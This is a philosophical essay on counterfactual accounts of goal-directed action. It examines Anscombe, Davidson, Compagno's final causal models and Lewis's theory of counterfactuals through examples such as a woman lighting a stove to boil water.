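# Counterfactual accounts of goal-directed behaviour

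## What does it mean to do something in order to bring something about?

To explain an act teleologically is to say what it was for. The term comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. People often explain one another's acts this way, usually with the phrase "in order to", as in "she went to the station in order to meet her sister". Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what makes these explanations true, and about whether they are really a kind of causal explanation. One answer, given by counterfactual accounts, is that their truth depends on whether the person would still have acted if she had not been after that result.

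Suppose a woman turns on a gas stove under a pot of water. The water boils, and the stove also burns gas, gives off carbon dioxide and warms the kitchen. She may well have known that all of this would happen, but if someone asks what she turned the stove on for, the answer is to boil the water. Learning more about stoves would not help to single out the boiling, because these effects occur together every time. Dario Compagno (2024) points out in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* that someone could know every effect of an act and still not know which of them was the reason for it.

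### Two ways of asking why

The question "Why is the water boiling?" has two good answers: the stove under it is on, and somebody wants to cook noodles. Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, uses this example to illustrate a distinction between causes, such as the stove, and ends, such as the noodles, which he takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The two answers are compatible, since explaining the boiling by its end doesn't deny that it also has a cause.

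Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where an answer gives a reason for acting. She saw that this could be circular, because picking out that sense of "Why?" requires already knowing what a reason for acting is, so she worked through cases. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's teaching guide *Anscombe's Intention*, someone who knocks a cup off a table explains that a face at the window made him jump, which is a cause. Someone else explains a killing by saying "He killed my father", which is a reason. Both answers mention something earlier than the act, so the order of events can't distinguish reasons from causes.

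Sometimes the question doesn't apply, for instance when the person replies that she didn't know she was doing the thing. This happens easily because one act can be described in many ways. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in explaining Anscombe's view, Oedipus struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally. Similarly, the woman at the stove may know that she is heating water but not that she is emptying the last gas canister. She can then say why she is heating water, but if asked why she is emptying the canister, she will say she wasn't aware of it.

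Where the question "What for?" applies, one can usually ask it again about the answer. Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. She treats these as descriptions of one action, ordered so that each gives the intention behind the one before. Similarly, the woman at the stove turns the knob to heat the pot, heats the pot to boil the water, and boils the water to cook noodles. "What for?" therefore tends to have several true answers. An intended effect is any effect for the sake of which the agent acts, whether it is a means to something further (the boiling) or the final goal (the noodles).

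### Intending, foreseeing and wanting

The woman expects the gas to burn, but if she doesn't act in order to burn it, the burning is a foreseen side effect. In a similar version of Anscombe's pump case, the man knows that the water is poisonous but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this is not the kind of answer that makes an action intentional. She then asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so, which is a fair worry about anyone with a motive to describe himself favourably.

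The distinction between intended and foreseen effects is much older than Anscombe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing it into the ethics of killing. Aquinas observed that one act may have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The modern textbook example compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the tactical bomber hits a military target and foresees that civilians will die. The deaths can be equally numerous and equally certain in both cases, but only the terror bomber drops bombs in order to kill civilians.

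Some philosophers have rejected the distinction between intended and merely foreseen consequences. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, counted every foreseen consequence of a voluntary act as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts Anscombe's attack on this definition. Whatever its merits in ethics, the definition doesn't help with the stove example. If the woman intends everything she foresees, then she intends the gas bill, and every consequence she foresaw is an answer to "What did you turn it on for?"

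"Intentionally" is a less reliable guide to purpose than "in order to". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that the man who knowingly goes on pumping does poison the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. And Joshua Knobe found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. So ordinary judgements about what someone did intentionally seem to mix purpose with blame. But nobody would say that the indifferent pumper pumped *in order to* poison anyone, and a theory of purpose has to get that judgement right.

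Wanting a result is also different from acting in order to bring it about. The woman may like a warm kitchen without having lit the stove to warm it. She then foresees, causes and wants the warmth, but it is still a side effect. A person can also have a desire for years without acting on it, whereas someone who intends something has to some degree committed herself to it. An intention can exist before any action, as when she plans in the morning to cook noodles in the evening. The kind of intention most relevant to "in order to" is what philosophers call the intention *with which* someone acts.

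The main rival to Anscombe's picture treats reasons as causes. Donald Davidson set it out in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). Many philosophers at the time were convinced that a reason could not be a cause, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. He argued that any act done for a reason has a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. The woman wants to boil water and believes that turning the knob will do it. Davidson also claimed that this pair causes the act, since a person can have a reason, and act, without acting *for* that reason. His account allows a reason to explain an act under one description but not another. A man flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts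 a prowler. His wish for light explains the flipping but not the alerting, although he did only one thing. On Davidson's view, then, "in order to boil the water" gives a causal explanation that also shows what the agent saw in her act. In 1963 he thought that talk of the intention with which someone acts did not refer to any state of the person, but he later abandoned that view and came to regard intending as the basic notion.

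### Counterfactuals and causal models

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If the stove had been off, the water would not have boiled." The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of when such sentences are true, and many people now use them to understand causation. On this view, the stove caused the water to boil if the water would not have boiled without it. We can't check this just by looking, because the stove was on, so we need some assumptions about how stoves and water behave.

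A causal graph records such assumptions. It has a node for each variable (anything that can take different values) and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains. In the kitchen example, arrows run from Stove to Water, Gas and Room. There is also an arrow from Mealtime to Stove, because mealtimes affect whether the stove is on, and one from Weather to Room, because mild weather also warms the room.

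A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that has causes in the model. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and assume that there is always a pot on the stove:

- Stove = Mealtime
- Water = Stove
- Gas = Stove
- Room = 1 if Stove = 1 or Weather = 1, and otherwise 0

Mealtime and Weather are background factors, whose values are set outside the model. As *Unintended Consequences* (2026) sets out, the background values and the equations together determine everything else in a model without loops. At mealtime on a cold day, for example, the stove is on, gas burns, the water boils and the room is warm.

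To find out what would have happened with the stove off, we replace the stove's equation with Stove = 0 and leave the others alone. This is an intervention, written do(Stove = 0) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work underlies most of this vocabulary. It is still mealtime and still cold, but no gas burns, the water doesn't boil and the room is chilly. An intervention removes the arrows into a variable and keeps the arrows out of it, so it affects only variables downstream. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) builds this into its definition. We can also intervene on the water, for example by filling the pot from a boiling kettle between meals, which amounts to do(Water = 1). The stove stays off, because boiling water doesn't turn on stoves. If the stove is on at mealtimes in order to boil the water, an ordinary arrow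 from Water to Stove therefore cannot represent that.

Intervening differs from observing, and the difference matters most when two variables share a cause. Say the woman also puts the radio on at mealtimes, for the news. Half the hours in a log of her kitchen are mealtimes. In those hours the stove is on 80% of the time and so is the radio; in the other hours each is on 10% of the time; and within either kind of hour the two have nothing to do with each other. Then

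P(Radio = 1 | Stove = 1) ≈ 0.72, but P(Radio = 1 | do(Stove = 1)) = 0.45.

The first number is the share of stove-on hours in which the radio is playing, which is high because the stove is mostly on at mealtimes. The second is the share one would get by switching the stove on regardless of the hour, which equals the share of all hours in which the radio is playing. Mealtime is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. Compagno's own example is hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and shark attacks.

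A collider is a common effect, and it misleads in another way. For example, a room's warmth depends on both the stove and the weather. Suppose the stove is on in half of all hours and the weather is mild in half, independently of each other. If we look only at hours when the room is warm, the weather must be mild whenever the stove is off, since something warmed the room. When the stove is on, the chance of mild weather is still a half. Selecting on the common effect has produced a correlation between two unrelated things. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) notes that people who keep their rooms at a steady temperature produce this kind of correlation between the season and their heaters. A purpose can therefore leave this pattern in the data.

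The kitchen log is observational data, because someone watched and recorded what happened. To get experimental data, the investigator sets a variable herself, ideally at random. She might toss a coin every hour and turn the stove on if it lands heads. The coin toss doesn't depend on mealtimes, so if the water boils after heads and not after tails, the stove is the cause. But the woman no longer decides when the stove is on, so the experiment shows what the stove does, not what she uses it for. To learn that, the investigator has to let the woman control the stove and change something else.

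### The intention counterfactual

Compagno's proposal is to treat ends much as Lewis and Pearl treat causes. He develops it inside causal models that mark one variable as an act and at least one of its effects as wanted, which he calls final models. The sentence at the centre of it is short:

*Had the agent not intended B, she would not have done A.*

This sentence, the intention counterfactual, is true when B is boiling the water, because the woman would not have turned on the stove had she not intended to boil the water. It is false when B is warming the kitchen, because she turned on the stove without ever intending to warm the kitchen. The counterfactual therefore separates the effect she intended from the one she didn't, as the question "What for?" seems to require. It also doesn't require the future to affect the past, since her turning on the stove depends on her intention to boil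 the water, which she can have even if the gas runs out before the water is hot.

The counterfactual must meet three conditions to serve as an account of purpose. First, it should be true of all purposeful acts and of nothing else. A woman who has two reasons for lighting the stove, either of them enough by itself, already seems to be a problem case. Second, it should say what acting for a purpose consists in. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm but is no part of what a storm is, and the counterfactual might be related to purpose in the same way, especially since it already contains the word "intended". Third, it should be possible to find out whether the counterfactual is true, although nobody can observe the same woman at the same stove at the same moment without the intention she had.

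## What does the counterfactual proposal say?

A stove can come on because of an electrical fault or because someone turns it on. Compagno builds his proposal in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* on this difference. He follows the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that to act is to interfere with the course of the world, so that something happens which would not have happened otherwise. Causal modelling already has a notation for interference, and Compagno uses it to write the act of turning on the stove as do(Stove = 1), while Stove = 1 means only that the stove is on.

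This use of the symbol is new. For Pearl, an intervention is an investigator's tool, and it doesn't matter why the investigator chose a particular value. But people turn on stoves because they want some of the effects, and in *A Counterfactual View of Intention* Compagno complains that researchers on causation have almost completely ignored this. He wants to explain the intervention itself.

### Listening

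Pearl says that an effect "listens to" its causes, meaning that its value depends on theirs. The warmth of a kitchen, for example, depends on the stove and the weather. Compagno extends this metaphor to acts, which he says listen to their effects.

A variable responds to all of its causes, whereas an act responds to only some of its effects. One reason is that effects go on indefinitely and nobody can think of them all. Gavrilo Princip, who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, could not have known that the Treaty of Versailles would end the war that followed. An act may also not respond to effects that the person knows about. Smokers know that smoking damages their lungs, but they smoke for the pleasure.

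Compagno describes acts as listening to their effects, but he denies that the future affects the past. He holds that the act of turning on the stove listens to the water, while the state of the stove does not. The metaphor seems to mean that whether the woman turns on the stove depends on whether she wants the water to boil.

In *Final models*, Compagno represents a goal-directed act by removing every arrow into it, as for any intervention, and then reversing the arrow between the act and each intended effect. For example, the arrow from Stove to Water becomes an arrow from Water to do(Stove). He keeps the original causal graph alongside the new one, because the act only makes sense if stoves heat water. A year later, he left the arrows unchanged and tagged the variables instead, using do() for the act and intend() for what the agent is aiming at.

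In *A Counterfactual View of Intention* the second tag becomes want(), and a final model is a causal model that has both tags. In Compagno's fireplace example, oxygen and wood cause fire, and fire causes heat and light. Putting do on the fire and want on the heat gives the hypothesis that people light fires for heat and not for light. Someone who thinks people want both can put want on both. The tags add no new variable to the model. This matters to Compagno, who agrees with Anscombe that to speak of intention is to describe events in a certain way rather than to refer to something further in the agent's head. In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) replace the tags with a pair of linked models, again without a variable for the intention.

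### Two conditionals

Compagno sets his counterfactual beside the ordinary causal one:

- 1* (for causes): if not A, then not B
- 2* (for ends): if not want(B), then not do(A)

Both lines use the same two variables, A and B. The first is shorthand for Lewis's idea and means that A is a cause of B, while the second means that B is an intended effect of A. For example, if I did not eat well, I would not be in good health, so eating well is a cause of my health. If I did not want to be in good health, I would not eat well, so I eat well for the sake of my health.

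In the 2023 paper, Compagno wrote the second conditional out in words, much as in 2*, and then abbreviated it as "want(B) implies do(A)". The abbreviation mistakenly reverses the condition. The counterfactual makes wanting B necessary for doing A, but the abbreviation makes it sufficient. A woman who wants boiling water and fills an electric kettle instead of lighting the stove is a counterexample to the abbreviation, but not to the counterfactual, which concerns what would happen without the want. Someone who lights the stove at six every morning out of habit, whatever she wants that day, satisfies the abbreviation, because she lights the stove whenever she wants boiling water at six. But the counterfactual is false of her, because she would have lit it anyway. The formula "do(A) implies want(B)" is closer, although it still turns a claim about one occasion into a general rule.

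The same passage shortens "if A didn't happen, then B would not have happened either" to "do(A) implies B", which has the same fault. This is probably loose notation rather than a second theory, since the direction is correct in the later papers, but the difference matters when one builds a model. An equation such as Stove = WantBoil makes the want both necessary and sufficient for the act, which is more than the counterfactual requires. Making it only necessary would take something like "Stove = 1 if WantBoil = 1 and the kettle is broken, and otherwise 0".

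Compagno also claims that evidence can bear on 2* only if 1* is true. His example is a person who performs magical rites to stay healthy. The rites do nothing for the person's health, so, Compagno argues, the intention leaves no observable trace in the world.

This is a claim about evidence, and it could still be true that the magician would not have performed the rites if he had not wanted to stay healthy. But a final model can't represent him, because only an effect of the act can carry the want tag, and health is not an effect of the rites. Final models have the same problem with any act that was never going to work.

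The proposal goes too far even as a claim about evidence. Suppose the magician performs the rites whenever he feels ill, stops when he recovers, and gives them up for good once a friend persuades him that they are useless. These facts are all observable, and they are good evidence about what the rites were for. His behaviour depends on his belief that the rites work, whether or not that belief is true. Compagno himself writes that the agent turns on the stove only if she believes that this will make the water boil. So the truth of 1* is useful mainly as a guide to what the agent believes, and it is a good guide to the extent that she understands the system she is acting on. Compagno and Zennaro explicitly assume that their agent knows the true causal graph.

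### Are intentions causes?

The two conditionals have the same form. If A is a cause of B because B would not have happened without A, then a want should be a cause of an act that would not have happened without it, which is roughly what Davidson thought. Compagno comes close to saying this when he writes that wanting the effect "produces" the doing of the cause. Yet he insists in all three papers that intentions are not causes, and he gives two arguments, one about selection and one about loops.

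The selection argument starts from the fact that all of a cause's effects are equally its effects. The burning of the gas is as much an effect of the stove as the boiling of the water. An intention, however, concerns only some of an act's effects. Compagno asks how an intention could select only some of them if it were a cause.

A causalist can accept that causation alone doesn't distinguish an action's goal from its other effects. If the woman's intention to boil water caused her to turn on the stove, then it also caused the gas to burn and the kitchen to warm up. But she intended only the boiling, because that is what her intention was an intention to bring about. The intention's content picks out the goal, so its causal powers don't have to. Similarly, a written order for ten sacks of flour might cause a van to burn diesel, a driver to hurt his back and the flour to arrive. It is an order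 for flour because of what is written on it, and it is still a cause of the delivery.

Davidson's theory has the same two parts: a thesis about what a reason consists of, and a separate thesis that reasons cause actions. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* treat his example of the light switch and the prowler as support for the first thesis. So an argument against Davidson would have to show that a state with content can't be a cause, and the selection argument doesn't attempt that.

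The loop argument starts by adding a variable for the intention to warm a room. According to Compagno, this variable would have to depend on the intended effect, the room's temperature. But the intention also leads to the heater being on, which affects the temperature. The model would then contain a cycle, which standard causal models don't allow. *Final models* makes the same point about smoking: if cigarettes raise serotonin and people smoke to raise serotonin, a graph that includes both facts has a cycle.

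Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948) answered an older version of this worry in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and conditions that held before or at the time of the event. The objection was that in purposive behaviour the future seems to influence the present. They replied that a person's behaviour is determined by her desire for the goal and her belief that the act will probably achieve it, both of which she has before she acts. The goal itself can't determine the behaviour, since she may never reach it. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, describes how this causal reading handles ordinary speech. On this reading, "He opened the refrigerator in order to get some beer" refers to his wanting beer and his thinking that opening the refrigerator was a way to get some,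 even though it may sound as if a future beer explains the opening.

Applied to the stove, the reply gives a model with no circle in it:

- WantBoil = Mealtime
- Stove = WantBoil
- Water = Stove

WantBoil represents the water's boiling in the sense that it is a want for the water to boil. But it depends on the time of day rather than on whether the water boils, since no arrow leaves Water.

The heater is a slightly harder case, because there the temperature really does come in twice. The room is cold, so the woman turns on the heating, so the room gets warm. But the cold comes before the act and the warmth after it. Compagno saw this himself. In a section of *Final models* headed "Can we do without final models?", Compagno builds a causal alternative that has one variable for the temperature before the act (T₀), another for the temperature afterwards (T₁), and an unobserved variable I for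 the intention to affect the temperature. Write 1 for good weather, for a heater that is on and for a high bill, and let temperature be 0 for cold, 1 for warm and 2 for hot. These equations then reproduce the two situations he lists:

- T₀ = Weather
- I = 1 if T₀ = 0, and otherwise 0
- Heating = I
- T₁ = Weather + Heating
- Bill = Heating

The arrows run from the earlier temperature to the intention, the heating and the later temperature, and none run back. Similarly, the cigarettes someone smokes one day may well affect how much they want one the next day, but not how much they wanted one the day before.

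So there is no loop. Compagno instead objects that this model no longer distinguishes causes from ends. He says we can conclude from the model that the heating would have been off if the weather had been good, but not that the agent would have left it off if she had been happy with the temperature.

The model that he offers as unable to express the intention counterfactual can in fact express it. Suppose the weather is bad, the room is cold, the intention is present and the heating is on. If we set the intention variable I to 0 and leave the other equations alone, the weather is still bad and the room still starts out cold, but the heating stays off, the room stays cold and the bill stays low. The intention counterfactual is therefore true in this model. We could also add a variable for the intention to run up a large bill. The heating doesn't depend on that variable, so setting it to 0 would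 change nothing. This is the right result, since nobody heats a room in order to run up a bill.

Compagno adds that one could delete the intention, I, from the graph without loss, because the weather already predicts whether the heating is on. Most intermediate causes can be left out without affecting predictions. We can predict from the position of a stove's knob whether the water will boil without including the flame in the model, even though the flame heats the water. But if we delete I, we can no longer use the graph to ask what would have happened without the intention, which was the question.

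His complaint is still partly right, because nothing in the equations specifies that I is an intention to warm the room. If we relabelled it "intention to run up the bill", every number would stay the same. We learn what the intention is about from its label, not from the arrows. A want tag makes this information part of the model by marking the variable that the agent is aiming at. This is an advantage of final models as a notation, but a causalist could use the same notation and say that the tag represents the content of a prior mental state.

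By 2026 Compagno and Zennaro were making a more modest version of the loop argument. They still object that an intention variable creates a cycle, but they grant that splitting the model into time steps removes it. This requires extra variables and more than one observation of the system, whereas they want a method for data with no time dimension. They also dislike treating the agent as one more mechanism, because the model then no longer separates what the system does by itself from what someone does to it. These may be good reasons for a statistician to prefer final models, but they don't show that intentions aren't causes.

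Some philosophers would accept that a later goal can cause earlier behaviour. Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, holds that within a broadly deterministic framework any account of teleology essentially involves the idea of backward causation. Hempel and Oppenheim's point about unreached goals is a difficulty for views like this. If the gas runs out before the water boils, the woman still turned on the stove in order to boil water, but no boiling occurred that could have caused her to do it.

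Alston, a critic of the causalist reply, finds it odd to think of "in order to" as reporting an act's history. When he tells someone that he is opening a window to get some fresh air, he seems to be saying what he is doing now, not what led up to it. But he also rejects accounts that leave out causal influence altogether, since they don't explain why the person is doing this rather than any of the countless other things she could be doing. He suggests that the intention guides the act while it is going on. The intention in the models above would then be present throughout the act and not just before it, but this doesn't help the loop argument, because an intention that steers the woman's hand as she turns the knob is still not the boiling of the water.

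### Acts by assumption

Compagno's method can address what an action was for, but it doesn't help decide whether something was an action, which has to be settled first. The analyst chooses which variable gets the do tag, and in *Final models* Compagno calls this choice arbitrary.

Compagno defends this by appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we interpret a thing's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. For Compagno, the same movement can be described as an event with causes or as an act with ends, and neither is the single correct description. A smoker's habit may have causes in her upbringing, such as parents who smoked, and an end in the pleasure she gets. He also has a technical reason for treating an act as uncaused only inside a final model. Causal inference relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two variables correlate,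 one causes the other or they share a cause. Compagno thinks that if some events in the world really were uncaused acts, this principle would fail and causal models would lose their basis. A causalist doesn't face this difficulty, because for her an act has causes like anything else.

The drawback of this position is that it lets us attribute goals to thermostats. Nothing in the definition of a final model prevents us from tagging a boiler with do and the room temperature with want, and concluding that the thermostat switches on the boiler in order to keep the room warm. Compagno accepts this and, following Dennett, advises keeping the intentional stance for behaviour that we can't explain more simply. That advice seems sensible, but it excludes the thermostat without relying on the counterfactual.

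Compagno answers that causal explanation is no better off, since nobody can observe causes either and every causal model rests on assumptions. The comparison only partly holds. If I assume that the stove heats the water, but the water stays cold, I learn that my assumption was wrong. On the account in *Final models*, no observation could show in the same way that it was wrong to call something an act. Compagno and Zennaro have since proposed a test for whether an agent has intervened in a system, but the test requires a causal graph that the investigator already trusts.

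## How do we decide what would have happened had she not intended it?

In the previous section's heating model, setting the intention to 0 left the heating off because we had written Heating = I. Whether that equation is right for a particular woman on a particular evening depends on what she would have done without the intention. We need a theory of counterfactuals to say what makes a claim about that correct, and Compagno relies on the one in David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973).

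### The closest worlds

Lewis's theory compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. To find out whether the water would have boiled with the stove off, we consider the worlds most like ours in which the stove is off. We ignore worlds in which the stove is off and a dragon heats the pot, because they differ too much from ours.

Lewis writes P □→ Q for "if P had been the case, Q would have been the case". In the version that Lewis (1979) gives in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, P □→ Q is true when a world with both P and Q is closer to the actual world than every world with P but without Q. If some P-worlds are the closest, this amounts to saying that Q is true in all of them. (If P is impossible, the counterfactual is trivially true.)

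Let I stand for "she intends to boil the water" and A for "she lights the stove". The intention counterfactual is ¬I □→ ¬A, where ¬ means "not". It is true if she does not light the stove in any of the closest worlds where she lacks the intention.

Lewis also assumed that no other world is as close to ours as ours is to itself, which philosophers call centring. This explains why the counterfactual is false when B is warming the kitchen. The woman didn't intend to warm the kitchen, so the closest world without that intention is the actual one, where she lit the stove. So if someone did A and the counterfactual is true, she must have intended B. But centring also makes the counterfactual true of a woman who is asleep upstairs with the stove off and doesn't intend to boil water. We can therefore use the counterfactual to work out what an act was for only if the act took place.

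Some inferences that are valid for "whenever" sentences fail for counterfactuals. One is strengthening the antecedent, which means adding a supposition to the "if" part. Perhaps the woman would have left the stove off if she had not intended to boil the water. It doesn't follow that she would have left it off if she had not intended to boil the water and the kitchen had been freezing. The added supposition takes us to more distant worlds, where she may light the stove for warmth.

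Transitivity fails too. Suppose that without the intention to boil water, the woman would have ordered noodles from a restaurant, and that without the intention to have noodles, she would have fried an egg. Then these two counterfactuals are true:

- If she had not intended to have noodles, she would not have intended to boil water.
- If she had not intended to boil water, she would not have lit the stove.

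But if she had not intended to have noodles, she would still have lit the stove to fry the egg. The second counterfactual is about a nearer world, in which she still wants noodles. So we can't establish the further purposes in one of Anscombe's chains just by linking counterfactuals about the more immediate ones. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, points out that a similar inference is valid, from P □→ Q and (P and Q) □→ R to P □→ R. Here the second premise would be false, because a woman who intends neither noodles nor boiling water would still light the stove to fry an egg.

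The third failure is contraposition, the step from "if P, then Q" to "if not Q, then not P". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives Lewis's example, in which Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away to avoid her. Olga wanted to see Boris, so if he had gone, she would still have gone. But it is false that if she had stayed away, he would have too, because he would then have been free to go.

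Contraposing the intention counterfactual gives A □→ I, which says that if she had lit the stove, she would have intended to boil the water. Whenever she does light it with that intention, centring makes A □→ I true, even if she would have lit the stove anyway and the intention counterfactual is therefore false. The reverse can happen on a day when she neither wants boiling water nor lights the stove. The intention counterfactual is then trivially true, but if she had lit the stove, it might have been to fry an egg. So knowing what she would have intended if she had acted doesn't tell us whether she would have acted without the intention.

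### Why the past stays as it was

This all depends on what makes one world closer than another. In 1973 Lewis relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity, and in 1975 Kit Fine showed that this gives wrong answers. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a fault stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so on Lewis's theory the counterfactual is false. The intention counterfactual faces the same objection. Suppose the woman lacks the intention, but a twitch of her hand turns the knob and dinner goes ahead. That world seems more like ours than one where the stove stays off and she has no dinner.

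Lewis replied that our offhand judgements of similarity are not the ones that matter for counterfactuals. He proposed four priorities, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things we care about.

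He calls the violations "miracles", meaning only that events in the other world break the laws of ours. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the laws are deterministic, so two worlds that both obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or at none.

We can apply the priorities to the woman at the stove. In one world, everything is as it actually was until just before six, when a few neurons fail to fire and she doesn't form the intention. This takes one small miracle, and the stove stays off. A world without any miracle would have to differ from ours throughout its past, so it does badly on the second priority. The world with the twitch needs a second small miracle and gains only an approximate match, so it does worse on the third. A perfect match afterwards would require removing every trace of the missing intention, including her surprise at what her hand had done,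 and Lewis thinks this would take a big miracle. The first world is therefore the closest, and the intention counterfactual is true.

Holding the past fixed also rules out what Lewis calls backtracking, reasoning from a change in the present to a change in its causes. In an example he borrows from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks we normally use the first reading, though he allows that some conversations make the second appropriate.

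An account of purpose needs the first reading too. Suppose the woman is thirsty, drinks a glass of cold water and then lights the stove to make tea. If we backtrack, we can argue that had she not intended to make tea, she must not have been thirsty, and so would not have drunk the water. The intention counterfactual would then imply that she drank the water in order to make tea. If we keep her thirst and remove only the intention, she still drinks the water, which is the right result. Lewis uses the same policy to avoid saying that a falling barometer causes a storm, because the air pressure would still have been low if the barometer had not fallen.

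The most serious objection to the four priorities comes from physics. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), argues that they fail to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. If we slightly change the positions of a few molecules in an egg that has just finished frying, then use the laws to work out what came before, we almost certainly get a strange past in which nobody cracked the egg. With only a small miracle, this world matches ours perfectly from then on. Lewis had thought that this would take a big miracle, so his priorities no longer explain why we should keep the actual past rather than the actual future.

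One reply is to stipulate that the past stays the same. Lewis describes a simpler rule, on which we keep the world exactly as it was until shortly before the time in question, make the supposition true with as little change as possible, and then let events follow the laws of nature. He says the rule works well in ordinary cases, but he rejects it as a general theory because it can't handle suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and because it rules out time travel in advance. Briggs's *Conditionals* describes a related proposal by Richmond Thomason and Anil Gupta, on which the alternative history must branch off from ours as late as possible. So although Elga's objection undermines Lewis's explanation of why the past stays fixed, we can still use the rule for the intention counterfactual.

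Other philosophers object to the miracle. It sounds odd to say that a law of nature would have been broken if the woman had chosen differently, but also odd to say that the early universe would have been different. In 2023, J. Dmitri Gallow developed a theory meant to avoid both results. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains how it works, though its author is not convinced.

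### What takes the intention's place?

Keeping the past fixed also makes it more likely that a new intention will replace the one we remove. If a miracle removes the woman's intention at one minute to six, the noodles are still on the counter and she is still hungry, so she may decide again to boil water. We can rule this out by supposing that she doesn't have the intention at any time when she might have lit the stove. But her hunger could still lead her to form a different intention.

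Suppose she walks to the shop for milk. The house is also out of bread, but she hasn't noticed because she has been thinking about milk. If she had not intended to buy milk, she would have looked in the bread bin, found it empty and gone to the shop for bread. Bread played no part in her actual decision, yet the intention counterfactual is false, because she would still have gone without intending to buy milk.

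The bread bin is empty before the miracle, so it is empty in the closest worlds too, and the woman then reacts to it in the normal way. The wrong verdict is therefore not peculiar to the four priorities. To get the right one, we have to say more precisely what "had she not intended to buy milk" means.

If we suppose that she has no intentions at all, too many effects count as her purposes, because the supposition is the same whichever effect we are asking about. She wouldn't go to the shop, so the counterfactual is true. But she wouldn't have lit the stove either, so warming the kitchen would count as one of her purposes even if it was only a side effect.

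A better version removes only the intention in question and puts nothing in its place. Lewis, discussing events in general, observes that the closest way for an event not to occur is for a very similar event to occur instead. But he thinks that when we suppose an event away, we imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history". If we remove the intention to buy milk in this way, the woman keeps her other actual intentions, which don't include buying bread, and stays at home.

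The opposite approach is to replace her intention with the nearest substitute. Instead of intending to buy milk, she might intend to buy oat milk, and she would still go to the shop. On this reading, nearly every intention counterfactual is false, since there is almost always some slightly different aim that would have led to the same act. The simpler rule that Lewis describes, to change as little as possible when making the supposition true, seems to favour this reading. The four priorities don't clearly exclude it either, since replacing an intention and deleting it may both take one small miracle.

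Finally, we could suppose that she is indifferent to having milk. This fits Compagno's want() tag, and it removes her reason for forming the intention again. But it doesn't stop her from going for bread. It is also hard to apply to means. The woman at the stove doesn't care about boiling water for its own sake, so in one sense she is already indifferent to it. To stop wanting it as a means, she would have to stop wanting noodles or stop believing that they need boiling water, and either change could affect much else that she does.

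The table shows what each reading implies about three cases. The correct answers are true, true and false.

| What we suppose | She went for milk and needed nothing else | She went for milk but would have gone for bread | She lit the stove without intending to warm the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intentions at all | True | True | True |
| This intention removed, nothing in its place | True | True | False |
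| The nearest substitute | False | False | False |
| Indifference to the result | True | False | False |

Clean excision is the only reading that gets all three right, but it requires us to add a supposition. A woman who is awake and out of bread would normally form an intention to buy some, so the counterfactual has to read "if she had not intended to buy milk *and had formed no new intention instead*, she would not have gone". This is a different claim from the original, because strengthening a counterfactual's antecedent can change its truth value. It is also less informative. If she wouldn't walk to the shop without some intention behind the walk, then removing the only one and ruling out replacements guarantees that she stays at home. But to know that it was the only one, we already have to know why she went.

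One might instead describe the act more precisely. Without the intention to buy milk, she would still have gone to the shop, but she wouldn't have walked straight to the fridge at the back. So if A is the walk exactly as it happened, the counterfactual is true. Lewis considers a similar move for causes and finds that it counts too many things as causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, for example, the victim's exact death depends on his dinner as well as on the poison. Similarly, describing the act this precisely counts too many things as purposes. Suppose the woman steps around a puddle to keep her shoes dry. Without that intention, she wouldn't have taken exactly that walk, but she didn't go to the shop in order to keep her shoes dry.

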